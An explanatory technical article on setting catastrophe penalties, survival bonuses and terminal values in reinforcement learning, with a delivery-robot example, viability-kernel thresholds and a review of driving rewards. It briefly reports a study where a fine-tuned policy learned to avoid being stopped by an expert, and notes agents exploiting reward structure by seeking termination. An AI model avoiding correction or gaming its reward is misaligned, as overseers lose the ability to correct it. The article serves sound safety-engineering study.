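The same dependence on the sign of rewards appears in AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate but that no computer could run. AIXI predicts its next observation with probabilities that may add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, after which it would observe and do nothing more. They prove that a value-maximising agent treats death exactly like entering a state where the reward is 0 forever.

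The next two results concern a version of the agent that knows its environment. Certain death has a value of 0. If no reward is negative and some action has a positive value, the agent avoids certain death. If every reward is negative, every other action has a value below 0, and the agent chooses death whenever it can. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore makes death the best outcome instead of the worst.

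For example, in a small environment from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives 2, but the risky action has a 1 in 2 chance of ending the episode before giving its reward. The reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ, so always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, they become −2 and −1. Always choosing the safe action is then worth −2 and always choosing the risky one is worth −1/3, so the agent should choose the risky action.

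Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safeguard, because an agent with such rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that a relatively safe way for it to end itself is hard to design. For example, the delivery robot's quickest way to end an episode is to fall down the stairs.

They also find that AIXI becomes more confident that its environment is safe each time it survives a risk, because it can never observe its own death. A reinforcement-learning agent in training, however, can learn from a fall in one episode and apply the lesson in the next.

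Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability means death, and they propose treating it instead as total ignorance about what comes next. An agent could act on that ignorance by assuming the worst continuation that the rewards allow. If the lowest reward is 0, that continuation is 0 forever, which has the same value as death. If rewards run from −1 to 0, it is −1 forever, so the agent no longer gains by seeking out the gap in its predictions. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and say that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. A designer can still make the agent pessimistic about what follows a catastrophe as a practical way to stop it from seeking one.

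### Comparing the remedies

The table shows each remedy applied to the delivery robot with C at 5, unless otherwise noted. It leaves out discounting and accidental falls.

| Design | Fall on the first step | Wander for 200 steps | Deliver by the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | −5.1 | −20 | 7 |
| Add 0.2 to every step | −4.9 | 20 | 13 |
| Raise C to 25 | −25.1 | −20 | 7 |
| Value the fallen state at −20 | −25.1 | −20 | 7 |
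| Charge the remaining step costs after a fall | −25 | −20 | 7 |
| Run every episode for 200 steps, with step costs after a fall but not after a delivery | −25 | −20 | 7 |
| The same, with 0.2 added to all 200 steps | 15 | 20 | 47 |

A **survival bonus** is a constant reward for each step that the agent avoids failure. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) added 0.2 per step for a simulated two-legged robot and 0.05 for a four-legged one, because penalties for effort and impact might otherwise have taught the robots to end episodes quickly. *HuMBLE* (2026) also adds a constant to a humanoid robot's reward for this purpose.

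The size of a survival bonus matters. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, then scored the policies without the bonus. A bonus of 1 did best by a wide margin. With no bonus, the walker struggled to discover a basic gait, and with too large a bonus, training produced policies that did poorly on the other parts of the reward. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), a simulated humanoid could earn almost 5,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps. The search method found such policies, so the researchers subtracted the bonus during training. A survival bonus is therefore safest when staying upright is most of the task, and a poor choice when the agent has a task to complete.

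A designer who reuses an existing environment should also check the reward on its terminal step. *SafeExplorer* (2026) used three simulated robots, each with a different reward on that step. One received an explicit −1, another received 0, and the third still received its constant bonus of 1, minus penalties for control and contact.

**A larger C** is the simplest remedy, and it leaves the reward for ordinary behaviour unchanged. If the designer knows the largest possible cost per step, c_max, then with discounting the total cost of continuing cannot exceed c_max/(1 − γ), so any C above that removes the incentive to crash. The developer of the traffic simulation objected that no fixed penalty could be robust, because the size required depends on the episode length and the scale of the rewards. But this bound holds for any episode length, and c_max accounts for the scale of the rewards. In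 the developer's four-vehicle example, the original reward could cost at most about 8.76 per step, so with γ at 0.99 a C of 876 would have been enough. The designer has to recalculate C whenever the step costs or the discount factor change. A penalty of that size may also make the agent overly cautious or its value estimates unstable.

**An explicit value for the terminal state** uses the same bound. The designer replaces the usual 0 after a catastrophe with −c_max/(1 − γ), so the code updates the value automatically when γ changes. A delivery should keep its value of 0, because valuing every ending at −20 would make a delivery worth −13 and could teach the robot to avoid customers. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*'s learned terminal reward, which appears in Jena and colleagues' table, also treats all endings alike. This probably explains why it succeeded only 26 per cent of the time with four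 doors.

Kobayashi's deliberately low terminal value does not require a known bound. The correction that it subtracts from V(s′) is based on two gaps:

- the difference between V(s′) and V(s);
- the difference between V(s) and r/(1 − γ), the value of receiving the present reward forever.

With Kobayashi's setting and γ = 0.99, the correction is about an eighth of the sum of the two gaps. If the delivery robot has settled into endless wandering, both estimates are −10. Its present reward of −0.1, repeated forever, is also worth −10, so both gaps and the correction are 0. A fall is then worth as much as going on, and the robot has no reason to avoid falling unless the designer adds a penalty, though it has no reason to fall either. The correction can also worsen performance when an ending is not a failure. In one simulated reaching task, where scores closer to 0 are better, one algorithm scored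 −11.4 with the correction and −7.3 when it kept V(s′).

Termination can also deter an agent too much, even without a penalty. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) fine-tuned an existing policy while an expert could stop it. Each stop was coded as a termination, and the added reward was 0 everywhere. The policy still learned to avoid being stopped, but it abandoned the behaviour it was supposed to preserve, and its success rate collapsed. The paper coded stops as truncations instead, which suits a supervisor's correction but not a catastrophe.

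**Subtracting the remaining step penalties** when the robot falls makes the total for any fall −20 − C, so any positive C makes falling worse than wandering until the time limit. A robot that falls at step 50, for example, immediately loses 15 for the other 150 steps. With discounting, the designer must discount the remaining penalties too. The amount to subtract is simple to calculate when every step has the same penalty. When penalties vary, as in the traffic simulation, the designer has to assume the highest one, or the agent may still gain by crashing during a stretch of high penalties. The amount also depends on the time left, so an agent that cannot observe the clock will receive different penalties for the same fall.

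**A fixed episode length** removes the problem with constants because every policy receives the constant the same number of times. In the last row of the table, adding 0.2 to all 200 steps raises every return by 40 and leaves their order unchanged. The designer still has to choose the rewards for steps after an event that would otherwise have ended the episode. If a robot still receives a penalty of 0.1 per step after delivering, the penalties total 20 on both routes and it has no reason to hurry. If the penalty stops when the robot falls, the robot again has an incentive to fall.

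"Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful" is a warning about episodes of varying length from imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations. It acknowledges that ending episodes early tends to speed up training, because more of the agent's experience then comes from situations where its actions still matter. If every episode lasts 200 steps, a robot that falls on step 10 spends the other 190 on the floor. A real robot may be too damaged to continue, in which case the designer can reset it and add the missing steps to the training data, with the reward that a fallen robot would have received.

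## Calculating how large the penalty must be when catastrophe can be avoided

A designer can calculate a sufficient penalty most easily when some policy never fails and an action always has the same result in the same state. The penalty then only has to make every action that leads to a catastrophe worth less than an action that keeps the agent safe. The delivery robot can fall by chance on either route, so suppose for now that it never slips, and that it falls only if it drives over the edge of the stairs.

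### A bound from the range of rewards

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives a formula for the penalty that needs only the range of the rewards, the discount factor and the time to failure. Its example of an irrecoverable state is a car that hasn't yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and too fast to stop. The designer specifies which states are catastrophes but does not have to list the irrecoverable ones, which would require knowing how the system moves. The designer only needs to know that once the agent enters an irrecoverable state, a catastrophe follows within H steps whatever the agent does.

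Suppose every ordinary reward lies between r_min and r_max, and that after a catastrophe the agent loses k on every step forever. At best, an unsafe action earns r_max on each of the first H steps, followed by the endless loss of k:

r_max·(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) − k·γᴴ/(1 − γ)

An agent that takes a safe action instead can stay safe forever. Even if it receives the lowest reward every time, its return is:

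r_min/(1 − γ)

The loss is large enough if the first amount is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for k gives:

k > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

Losing k forever is equivalent to a single loss of k/(1 − γ), so the one-off penalty must satisfy:

C > [(r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max] / (1 − γ)

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ at 0.99, if failure takes 10 steps, k must exceed 0.106 and C must exceed about 10.6. If it takes 100 steps, k must exceed 1.73 and C about 173. The paper's formula gives k, which can easily be mistaken for C, the penalty subtracted once at the end of the episode. In the 10-step case, a designer who made this mistake would subtract 0.106, a hundredth of the required penalty.

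The proof is also off by one step. It allows H steps from the unsafe action to the catastrophe, but the paper defines H from the irrecoverable state, which the agent enters one step after that action. Replacing H with H + 1 in the formula corrects this and raises the two thresholds to about 11.7 and 176.

The formula sometimes gives a negative number. If rewards run from 0.5 to 1 and H is 10, k only has to exceed −0.45, so no penalty is necessary. Ending the episode is enough to deter the agent from failing, because it would lose so much future reward.

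The formula doesn't work without discounting, because 1 − γ is then 0. For tasks that always end, *ROSARL* uses a limit on the number of steps instead. When there is no randomness, its penalty is the reward range multiplied by the most steps any policy can take to reach an ending, excluding policies that never reach one. With rewards from 0 to 1 and at most 200 steps, the penalty is 200.

### The threshold for a safe value function

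The formula from Thomas and colleagues is pessimistic because it assumes that the agent earns the highest possible reward on its way to the catastrophe and the lowest possible reward while safe. Massiani and colleagues treat the rewards in safe and irrecoverable states separately. They start from the *viability kernel*, the set of all states from which at least one policy can avoid the catastrophe forever. An agent that leaves this set fails within H steps.

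Their theorem guarantees safety for any penalty above this threshold:

C* = [R_doomed·(1 − γ^(H+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_safe] / γᴴ

- R_doomed is the highest ordinary reward available outside the viability kernel. The fraction after it adds up this reward over the time until the catastrophe.
- R_out is the highest reward for any action that leaves the kernel or takes place outside it, and R_in is the lowest reward for an action that stays inside. Their difference limits what the agent can gain on the step when it leaves.
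- V_safe is the return of the best safe policy from the worst state in the kernel.
- Dividing by γᴴ makes up for the discounting of a penalty that arrives H steps late.

With the most pessimistic inputs for rewards from 0 to 1, the formula gives about 12.7 for H = 10 and 177 for H = 100. Each figure is 1 higher than the corrected bound from Thomas and colleagues because the formula also allows an ordinary reward in the failed state. The formula's advantage comes when the designer knows more about the rewards than their range.

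In the version of the delivery task without slips, suppose that γ is 0.99, a fall takes 3 steps and the customer is never more than 30 steps away. The rewards range from −0.1 for an ordinary step to 9.9 for the last step of a delivery, so the corrected range formula requires a C of about 51. But a falling robot loses 0.1 on every step, so R_doomed, R_out and R_in are all −0.1. V_safe is 0, the value of having finished, because the robot can expect a positive return from every other safe state. The threshold is therefore about −0.4, so a fully trained robot would avoid the stairs' edge even without a penalty.

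The theorem covers only the best policy, so the designer should also check the earlier condition for termination-seeking. For a robot that has not yet found a customer and expects to wander forever, replacing V_safe with −10 raises the threshold to about 9.9.

Above the threshold, raising C does not change which safe policy is best. A policy that stays in the viability kernel never incurs the penalty, so its return is the same whether C is 200 or 2 million. A larger C lowers only the returns of policies that fail, which were already inferior. Massiani and colleagues call a value function a *safe value function* if every policy that is optimal under it is safe and is also the best of the safe policies.

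Raising the penalty above the sufficient level therefore does not make a perfectly trained agent more cautious in a world without randomness, contrary to common intuition. A robot, for example, would drive as close to the edge with a huge penalty as with a barely sufficient one, because driving close is harmless unless it goes over. Any extra caution must come from chance, imperfect learning or the way the algorithm explores. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to be preferable in practice, because very large ones cause numerical problems.

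### Time to failure and discounting

Both formulas divide by γᴴ, so the threshold grows exponentially with the time to failure. The table gives the one-off penalty from Thomas and colleagues' formula, without the extra step.

| γ | H = 10, rewards 0 to 1 | H = 100, rewards 0 to 1 | H = 1,000, rewards 0 to 1 | H = 100, rewards −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18.7 | 376,000 | about 6 × 10⁴⁶ | 376,000 |
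| 0.99 | 10.6 | 173 | 2.3 million | 273 |
| 0.999 | 10.1 | 105 | 1,720 | 1,105 |

At γ = 0.9, a penalty 100 steps away is discounted so heavily that it must be enormous to affect the present decision. Raising γ reduces this discounting, but if ordinary rewards are negative, it also gives more weight to the endless losses of staying safe. As γ increases, the threshold in the last column therefore falls from 376,000 to 273 and then rises to 1,105.

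Massiani and colleagues show the same pattern with a robot on a shelf. The robot receives a reward of -1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where the reward becomes 0. If it drives off the near end, it receives +1 per unit of time while it falls, then hits the ground and breaks. The reward is deliberately bad, so that without a penalty a robot near the edge earns more by driving off.

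Time is continuous in this example, and a number τ sets how far ahead the agent looks, with γ = e^(−1/τ). If crossing the shelf takes time A and falling takes time T, the penalty must exceed:

C* = τ·(2 − e^(−A/τ))·e^(T/τ) − τ

The general theorem only provides a sufficient penalty, but here it gives exactly the smallest sufficient penalty. In the paper's plots, crossing takes 5 units of time. With τ = 1, the threshold is 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit and 295 if the fall takes 5. The robot breaks in the same way in both cases, so a slower failure requires a larger penalty even when it does no more damage.

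When the fall takes 1 unit, the threshold is 59 at τ = 0.2, 4.4 at τ = 1 and 5.9 at τ = 100. It approaches 6 as discounting disappears, because a robot at the edge has to accept 5 units of loss to cross the shelf and give up 1 unit of gain from falling.

The designer can avoid most of the exponential growth by applying the penalty earlier. Suppose the robot receives it when it leaves the shelf instead of when it hits the ground. With τ at 1 and a fall of 5 units, the penalty then only has to exceed about 2, even if the robot still collects its reward on the way down. Massiani and colleagues connect this to the engineering advice to "fail fast", since it is better to penalise the first irrecoverable state than a later one it leads to.

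A penalty that comes before the catastrophe should not apply in any state from which the agent can still save itself, or it will change which policy is best. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) gives precise conditions for such a penalty. It must be 0 for every action that keeps the agent in the viability kernel, and positive at some point on every path from the kernel into failure. For the delivery robot, a penalty when a wheel goes irreversibly over the edge meets both conditions, but a penalty at 15 degrees of tilt breaks the first if the robot could still have recovered.

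### Where to place the ordinary rewards

A second example from Massiani and colleagues shows how much the ordinary rewards matter. A simplified satellite can fire a thruster towards or away from the planet. It fails if its height falls to 1 or rises to 15, where it loses radio contact. Its task is to settle at a height of 10 with no vertical speed. It makes one decision per second and γ is 0.6, so a penalty 10 seconds away is discounted to 0.6 per cent of its size.

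The system is small enough to compute its values on a grid of about 120,000 states. Massiani and colleagues tried three rewards that might each seem a reasonable description of the task:

| Ordinary reward | Penalty needed for safety |
|---|---|
| 1 at the target height with no vertical speed, 0 elsewhere | anything above 0 |
| 1 within a distance of 1 from the target height, at any speed | 111 |
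| −1 at a vertical speed of 2 or more, minus the square of the thrust | 136 |

The second reward also goes to a satellite passing through the target height too fast to avoid failure. The third penalises safe satellites for the speed and thrust they may need to recover, so some safe states have lower value than irrecoverable ones unless the catastrophe penalty is large. Neither reward exceeds 1 or falls below −2 on a single step, but the required penalties are over 100.

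These results follow from the threshold formula. A positive reward in a safe state can only raise V_safe or R_in, and a negative reward in an irrecoverable state can only lower R_doomed or R_out, so neither can raise the threshold. Positive rewards in irrecoverable states and negative rewards in safe ones can. For someone writing a reward, this suggests several rules:

- Reward success where the agent can still avoid failure. If the delivery robot earns points for moving closer to the customer, it may earn them while tumbling down the stairs.
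- Use penalties in safe states, such as the delivery robot's step penalty, sparingly.
- Where the boundary of the viability kernel is uncertain, give positive rewards only in states that are clearly recoverable, and add extra penalties only in states that clearly are not.
- Apply the catastrophe penalty at the earliest event that makes the catastrophe certain.

In a task that can continue forever, a constant survival bonus b doesn't break the first rule, even though the agent also collects it in irrecoverable states. The bonus adds b/(1 − γ) to the value of staying safe and less than that to the value of a path that fails, so it doesn't raise the required penalty.

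A reward can follow the rules and still describe the task poorly. Massiani and colleagues point out that extra rewards of the harmless kind keep the best policy safe but may change which safe policy is best. For example, a delivery robot that earns points for standing in the middle of a wide corridor will not fall, but it may stay there instead of making deliveries.

If the penalty is above the threshold, the designer can also use the values to find the safe states. The values drop sharply at the boundary of the viability kernel, so a cutoff can separate the states inside it from those outside. For the satellite with a penalty and no other reward, a cutoff of 0 works. With the third reward in the table, the cutoff must lie between −4.54 and −4.53, which leaves almost no room for error in the estimates.

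### Testing the assumptions

The first assumption is that the time to failure has an upper limit. For the car, the limit is the time it needs to stop. At 20 metres per second, slowing by 5 metres per second every second, it stops in 4 seconds. With ten decisions per second, H is at most 40, and the bound for rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99 is about 49. Changing the control rate also changes the safety margin. If an engineer increases the rate to 100 decisions per second and leaves γ alone, H becomes 400 and the bound rises to about 5,500. Raising γ to 0.999 and dividing the ordinary rewards by ten brings the bound back to about 49.

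Many mathematical models have no such limit. In a smooth model of a balancing pole, the closer the pole starts to its balance point, the longer it takes to fall, with no maximum. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption conflicts with the smoothness engineers usually assume in continuous time, but they argue that the smooth models are wrong about this detail. One standard model of walking implies that a robot could take infinitely many steps before an unavoidable fall, which real robots and people do not do. A model of honeybee landings similarly predicts that the bee never touches down, but real bees extend their legs and land.

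This defence is reasonable for machines that fail quickly. It is less convincing for a failure that an agent can postpone, such as a battery slowly running down far from a charger. A finite grid of states guarantees some limit, but it could be thousands of steps. The threshold is then finite but may be far too large to use, so the designer should look for an earlier event to penalise.

The second assumption is that the range of rewards is known. The algorithm from Thomas and colleagues estimates the range from the rewards seen so far and recalculates the penalty during training. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess the range, but rare rewards can make the penalty jump. Before its first delivery, the robot has received only rewards of −0.1, and the formula gives a C of 10. After the first delivery, the range extends to 9.9 and C becomes about 51. The value estimates the robot learned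 under the smaller penalty are then out of date.

The third assumption is that the agent knows the exact value of each action. At the threshold, the unsafe action may be only slightly worse than the safe one, so a small error could make the agent rank it higher. Increasing C by 1 widens the gap by at least γᴴ. If each estimate could be wrong by 1 and H is 100, the designer would need to add about 5.5 to C to keep the safe action ranked higher. This calculation assumes that the errors don't grow with the penalty.

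Thomas and colleagues give a more careful analysis of an agent that learns to predict the results of its actions. For each action, the agent predicts a set of possible next states, which must always include the true one. It then values each action by its worst predicted outcome. Thomas and colleagues prove that if at least one action is still worth r_min/(1 − γ) or more, the action with the highest value is safe. In unfamiliar states, the set of predictions may be so wide that no action reaches this threshold, and the theorem then gives no guarantee. Their experiments used the average of the predictions, which the theorem doesn't cover, because using the worst one seemed to make the agent too cautious to explore.

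The last assumption, that there is no randomness, is the hardest to satisfy. Massiani and colleagues expect their results to extend to random disturbances if the designer uses a stricter safe set, containing only states from which a policy can avoid failure whatever disturbances occur. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines its viability kernel this way. For a robot that faces only small bumps, this set might be large. But the original delivery robot can fall on either route, so its only policy without risk is to stay at the dock. A large enough penalty would produce a timid agent that never leaves it.

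A looser definition allows some risk. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes a state from its safe set only if failure within a fixed number of steps is unavoidable with high probability. This definition is more realistic, but Massiani and colleagues show that their theorem does not generally hold when the designer tolerates a nonzero risk.

Thomas and colleagues also sketch an extension to random environments. They call an action irrecoverable if the chance of an eventual catastrophe is at least p even with the best choices afterwards, and they assume that after any such action the chance of a catastrophe within H steps is at least q. Their formula requires q·γᴴ to be greater than p, which contradicts their statement elsewhere that q cannot exceed p. The sketch could still apply where no action has an intermediate risk. For example, if safe actions lead to a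 catastrophe less than 1 per cent of the time and dangerous ones lead to it within 10 steps at least half the time, then p can be 0.01 and q can be 0.5.

### Neural networks and later work

Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when an agent stores its value estimates in a neural network, as most modern agents do. Their proof depends on the values of safe and irrecoverable states being independent, so that a larger penalty lowers only the values of irrecoverable states. A network uses the same parameters to estimate both, so training it to give a very low value to the far side of the stairs' edge can also change its estimates for the safe floor nearby.

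Work from 2025 and 2026 partly answers this question. The 2025 paper by Massiani and colleagues extends the theory to a family of algorithms that includes soft actor-critic (SAC), which is commonly used to train robots. These algorithms encourage random choices by adding a bonus equal to a *temperature*, α, times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The resulting policy gives every action some probability, including driving off the edge, so no finite penalty can make it perfectly safe.

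A finite penalty can make each fatal action as unlikely as the designer wants. The sufficient penalty rises in proportion to the temperature, α, but only slowly as the permitted probability shrinks. With γ at 0.99, H at 100 and α at 0.2, cutting the permitted probability from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent adds only about 1.3 to the penalty in the formula. But this probability applies to each decision, so an agent that spends 1,000 steps beside an edge, with a 0.1 per cent chance of going over at each step, has about a 63 per cent chance of falling.

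The paper's remedy is to deploy only the most likely action in each state. Above some finite penalty, this policy is safe and matches the most likely actions of the best policy under a strict safety constraint. A higher temperature also tends to keep the policy further from danger, because more actions are safe away from the edge. The 2023 theory lacked this reason for caution, but a designer who raises the temperature may also need to raise C. Ending the episode at the catastrophe helps here because the agent then stops collecting the bonus for randomness.

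These proofs still assume exact values, a finite number of states and no randomness, so the experiments with neural networks are a separate test. Massiani and colleagues trained SAC 25 times at each of ten temperatures and ran every trained policy for 100 episodes using its most likely actions. In a pendulum task with a penalty of 90, no policy failed unless the experimenters disturbed it. In Hopper, the one-legged robot, between 0 and 11 per cent of undisturbed episodes ended in failure, depending on the temperature. The Hopper penalty is 500 in the paper's text but 300 in its table of settings, and the paper does not test whether a larger penalty would have removed the failures.

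Higher temperatures made Hopper more resistant to disturbances. With random changes of up to half the maximum motor command, it avoided failure in 31 per cent of episodes at a temperature of 0.1 and 92 per cent at 0.8. But at high temperatures some training runs produced a robot that stood still, so avoiding failure in these tests is not evidence that the robot can do its task.

According to *CSPO* (2026), a finite penalty can reproduce a constraint exactly only if the penalty has a suitable form and the problem meets further conditions. A smooth penalty, such as the square of the amount by which the agent exceeds its limit, usually has to grow without bound. The catastrophe penalty has a better form because the expected penalty rises in direct proportion to the discounted probability of failure, even when that probability is small. A finite catastrophe penalty can therefore be exact in principle,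 but its form does not guarantee that the other conditions hold when a neural network learns from random data.

Researchers who need a guarantee can instead restrict the agent's actions directly. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual methods, which build constraints into the training objective, give no formal guarantee about the trained policy. Their method first trains a backup policy to steer the system into a small region that they can prove safe. At each step, a final layer of the main policy's network changes the proposed action only as much as needed to ensure that the backup policy can still reach that region. The agents in their tests, which included a simulated quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state, stayed safe in every trial. This method removes the need to choose C, but it still requires an accurate model of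 the machine because the proof assumes known dynamics without randomness.

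## Setting the penalty when some risk cannot be removed

When every useful action carries some risk, as both of the delivery robot's routes do, C determines how much risk the agent accepts in exchange for other rewards. An action that raises the chance of a catastrophe by q raises the expected penalty by qC, so the agent takes the extra risk whenever it gains more than qC in other rewards.

### The robot's three choices

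On the stairs, the robot has a 99 per cent chance of a return of 9 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1 + C. The corridor gives 7 with probability 0.999 and a loss of 3 + C with probability 0.001. The expected returns are:

- stairs: 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × (1 + C) = 8.9 − 0.01C
- corridor: 0.999 × 7 − 0.001 × (3 + C) = 6.99 − 0.001C
- dock: 0

| C | Stairs | Corridor | Dock | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
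| 0 | 8.9 | 6.99 | 0 | stairs |
| 100 | 7.9 | 6.89 | 0 | stairs |
| 1,000 | −1.1 | 5.99 | 0 | corridor |
| 5,000 | −41.1 | 1.99 | 0 | corridor |
| 10,000 | −91.1 | −3.01 | 0 | dock |

Taking the corridor instead of the stairs reduces the return by 1.91 points per trip and prevents 0.009 falls, which is 1.91/0.009, or about 212 points, per fall prevented. The robot therefore takes the corridor, as the designer intends, only if the penalty C is between about 212 and 6,990. Below that range it takes the stairs, and above it the corridor's expected return is negative, so the robot stays at the dock.

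When C is 10,000, a robot that stays docked has found the best policy for its reward, because a trip down the corridor loses 3 points on average. More training would only reinforce that policy. To get the robot to leave the dock, the designer has to change the reward or make the corridor safer. An agent can also become too cautious because it has learned badly, and in that case better training may help.

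### How the workable range moves

The upper limit is 33 times the lower one, but this may leave less room for error than it seems to, because both limits depend on numbers that the designer may not know or may change for other reasons.

| Version of the example | Corridor is best when C is between |
|---|---|
| Original | 212 and 6,990 |
| Step penalty of 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 434 and 3,990 |
| Delivery reward of 100 instead of 10 | 122 and 96,900 |
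| Corridor falls on 1 trip in 200 | 390 and 1,390 |
| Corridor falls on 1 trip in 125 | no value of C |

Doubling the step penalty sends the robot back to the stairs if C is 300, but leaves it at the dock if C is 5,000.

Raising the delivery reward widens the range and can keep the robot from refusing to deliver, but it also makes the robot accept more danger to complete a delivery. With C at 1,000 and a delivery reward of 10, the robot will use the corridor as long as it falls on fewer than about 1 trip in 144. With a reward of 100, the corridor would still be better than staying at the dock if the robot fell in the corridor on 1 trip in 12, though the stairs would be better than either. The higher reward is justified only if a delivery is worth that much.

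In the last row, the corridor is still safer than the stairs, with 8 falls per 1,000 trips instead of 10, but no penalty makes it the best choice. The stairs have a higher expected return than the corridor until C reaches 990, but that return drops to 0 at C = 890, and above that staying at the dock is better than either route. The corridor is the best choice for some C only if its ordinary reward per unit of risk is higher than that of the stairs. In this example, that means falling on fewer than about 1 trip in 129.

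### The prices in published driving rewards

The same calculation can show how much risk of catastrophe someone else's reward accepts in exchange for other gains. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to drive and examined ten of the rewards in detail. Only one of those ten publications fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time steps, so Knox and colleagues got the missing details from the other publications' authors.

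For each reward, they estimated the return from three trips:

- the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination;
- the car stays parked;
- the car arrives safely.

Nine of the ten driving tasks included collisions. In seven of those nine, the reward function gave a higher return to a certain crash than to leaving the car parked, although anyone would rather leave it parked.

| Task | Penalty for the collision | Crash halfway | Stay parked |
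|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a junction | 10 | −10.1 | −1 |
| Driving through a crowd | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | about −2,342 | −120 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 |
| Town, scored mainly on distance | at most 0.00002 | 501 | 0 |
| Town, scored mainly on speed | 100 | 16,900 | 0 |
| Town, with a separate motion planner | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711 |
| Town, scored on matching a target speed | 1 | 599 | 25 |
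| Highway | 10 | about 670 | 0 |
| Racing game | none | 532,980 | 0 |

In most of the failing cases, the car earns so much reward for speed or distance that the collision penalty barely matters. In the fourth row, a metre of progress earns 1 point, while the damage from a crash that destroys the car subtracts 0.00002. Another fault of the reward with a motion planner is that a parked car loses points at every step for being below its target speed.

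All nine rewards give the highest return to a safe arrival, so these figures do not mean that the cars would crash on purpose. But seven of the rewards give a higher return for driving than for staying parked even if every trip ends in a crash halfway, so they set no limit on how dangerous a car's driving can be before it should stop.

The junction and crowd rewards do set a limit. Knox and colleagues found it by asking what success rate p would make driving exactly as good as staying parked:

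return if parked = p × return if successful + (1 − p) × return if it crashes

For the junction, a successful crossing is worth 0.8, so the break-even probability of success, p, satisfies −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), which gives p = 0.835. At that probability, the car makes about five successful crossings for each crash. Each crossing covers about 20 metres, and adding half a crossing for the crash itself gives 0.11 kilometres per collision. At any lower crash rate, this reward favours driving.

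The crowd reward is stricter. A successful trip of 40 metres is worth −31.42, and p comes out at 0.9617, or 1.02 kilometres per collision. (The paper prints a return of −515.71 for the crash, but the reward formula and the value of p both fit about −2,342.)

Knox and colleagues compared these limits with estimates of how far American drivers travel per police-reported collision. The least safe drivers they considered were drunk 16- and 17-year-olds, whose crash risk they put at 37 times that of sober drivers of the same age. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers and still be acceptable. That ratio implies that the teenagers travel roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision.

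The comparison is rough. Knox and colleagues note that the racing game was never meant to produce safe driving. Police reports also miss many minor bumps, and a kilometre of junctions or crowds is more dangerous than an average kilometre. These differences probably explain part of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000. The calculations leave out discounting, although nearly all of the projects used it in training. For the roundabout, discounting at the published rate of 0.99 per decision would still leave the crash at about 500 and the parked car at about −30.

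The junction reward gives 1 for a successful crossing and a penalty of 10 for a collision. By the same formula, the penalty would have to rise to about 180,000 for the reward to favour driving only when the car travels more than 2,000 kilometres, or about 100,000 crossings, per collision.

Penalties probably stayed low because researchers chose them by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the algorithm learned to drive satisfactorily. Researchers who work this way are likely to reject a high collision penalty early, because a policy that still crashes often earns more reward by staying parked. For example, if the delivery robot still falls on 1 corridor trip in 20, it earns more by staying at the dock whenever C is above 130. Once trained, it takes the stairs whenever C is below 212, so no fixed penalty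 can both get it to leave the dock early in training and keep it off the stairs later. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a low collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the publications they examined added up the terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, which gives safety no priority when the terms conflict. Others weighted the terms, usually by hand and with little to guide the choice. They also warn that a car behind an obstacle may crash into it because waiting is penalized more than crashing. The roundabout reward can create this incentive. It takes away 1 point per second and 10 for a collision, so a car that expects to be blocked for the rest of the episode loses fewer points by crashing if more than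 about 10 seconds remain.

Abouelazm and colleagues discuss ranking the objectives instead of adding them, so that comfort, for example, counts only after the car meets its safety threshold. This replaces the weights with thresholds that someone has to tune. The only method they found for checking a driving reward was the set of manual tests from Knox and colleagues, and they doubt that anyone can apply all of them by hand to realistic driving. The parked-car test, however, takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

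### Why a penalty cannot hit a chosen level of risk

Designers often have in mind a limit on how often catastrophes happen, rather than a penalty for each one. Suppose the robot's operator will accept up to 5 falls per 1,000 trips. Raising the penalty C lowers the fall rate in jumps rather than smoothly to 5. The rate is 10 per 1,000 while C is below 212, then drops to 1, and drops to 0 above 6,990.

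To get exactly 5, the robot would have to take the stairs on 4 trips out of 9 and the corridor on the rest. This mixture also earns the most ordinary reward within the limit, about 7.84 per trip. But it is an optimal policy only when C is exactly 1.91/0.009. At that penalty, always taking the stairs and always taking the corridor are just as good as the mixture.

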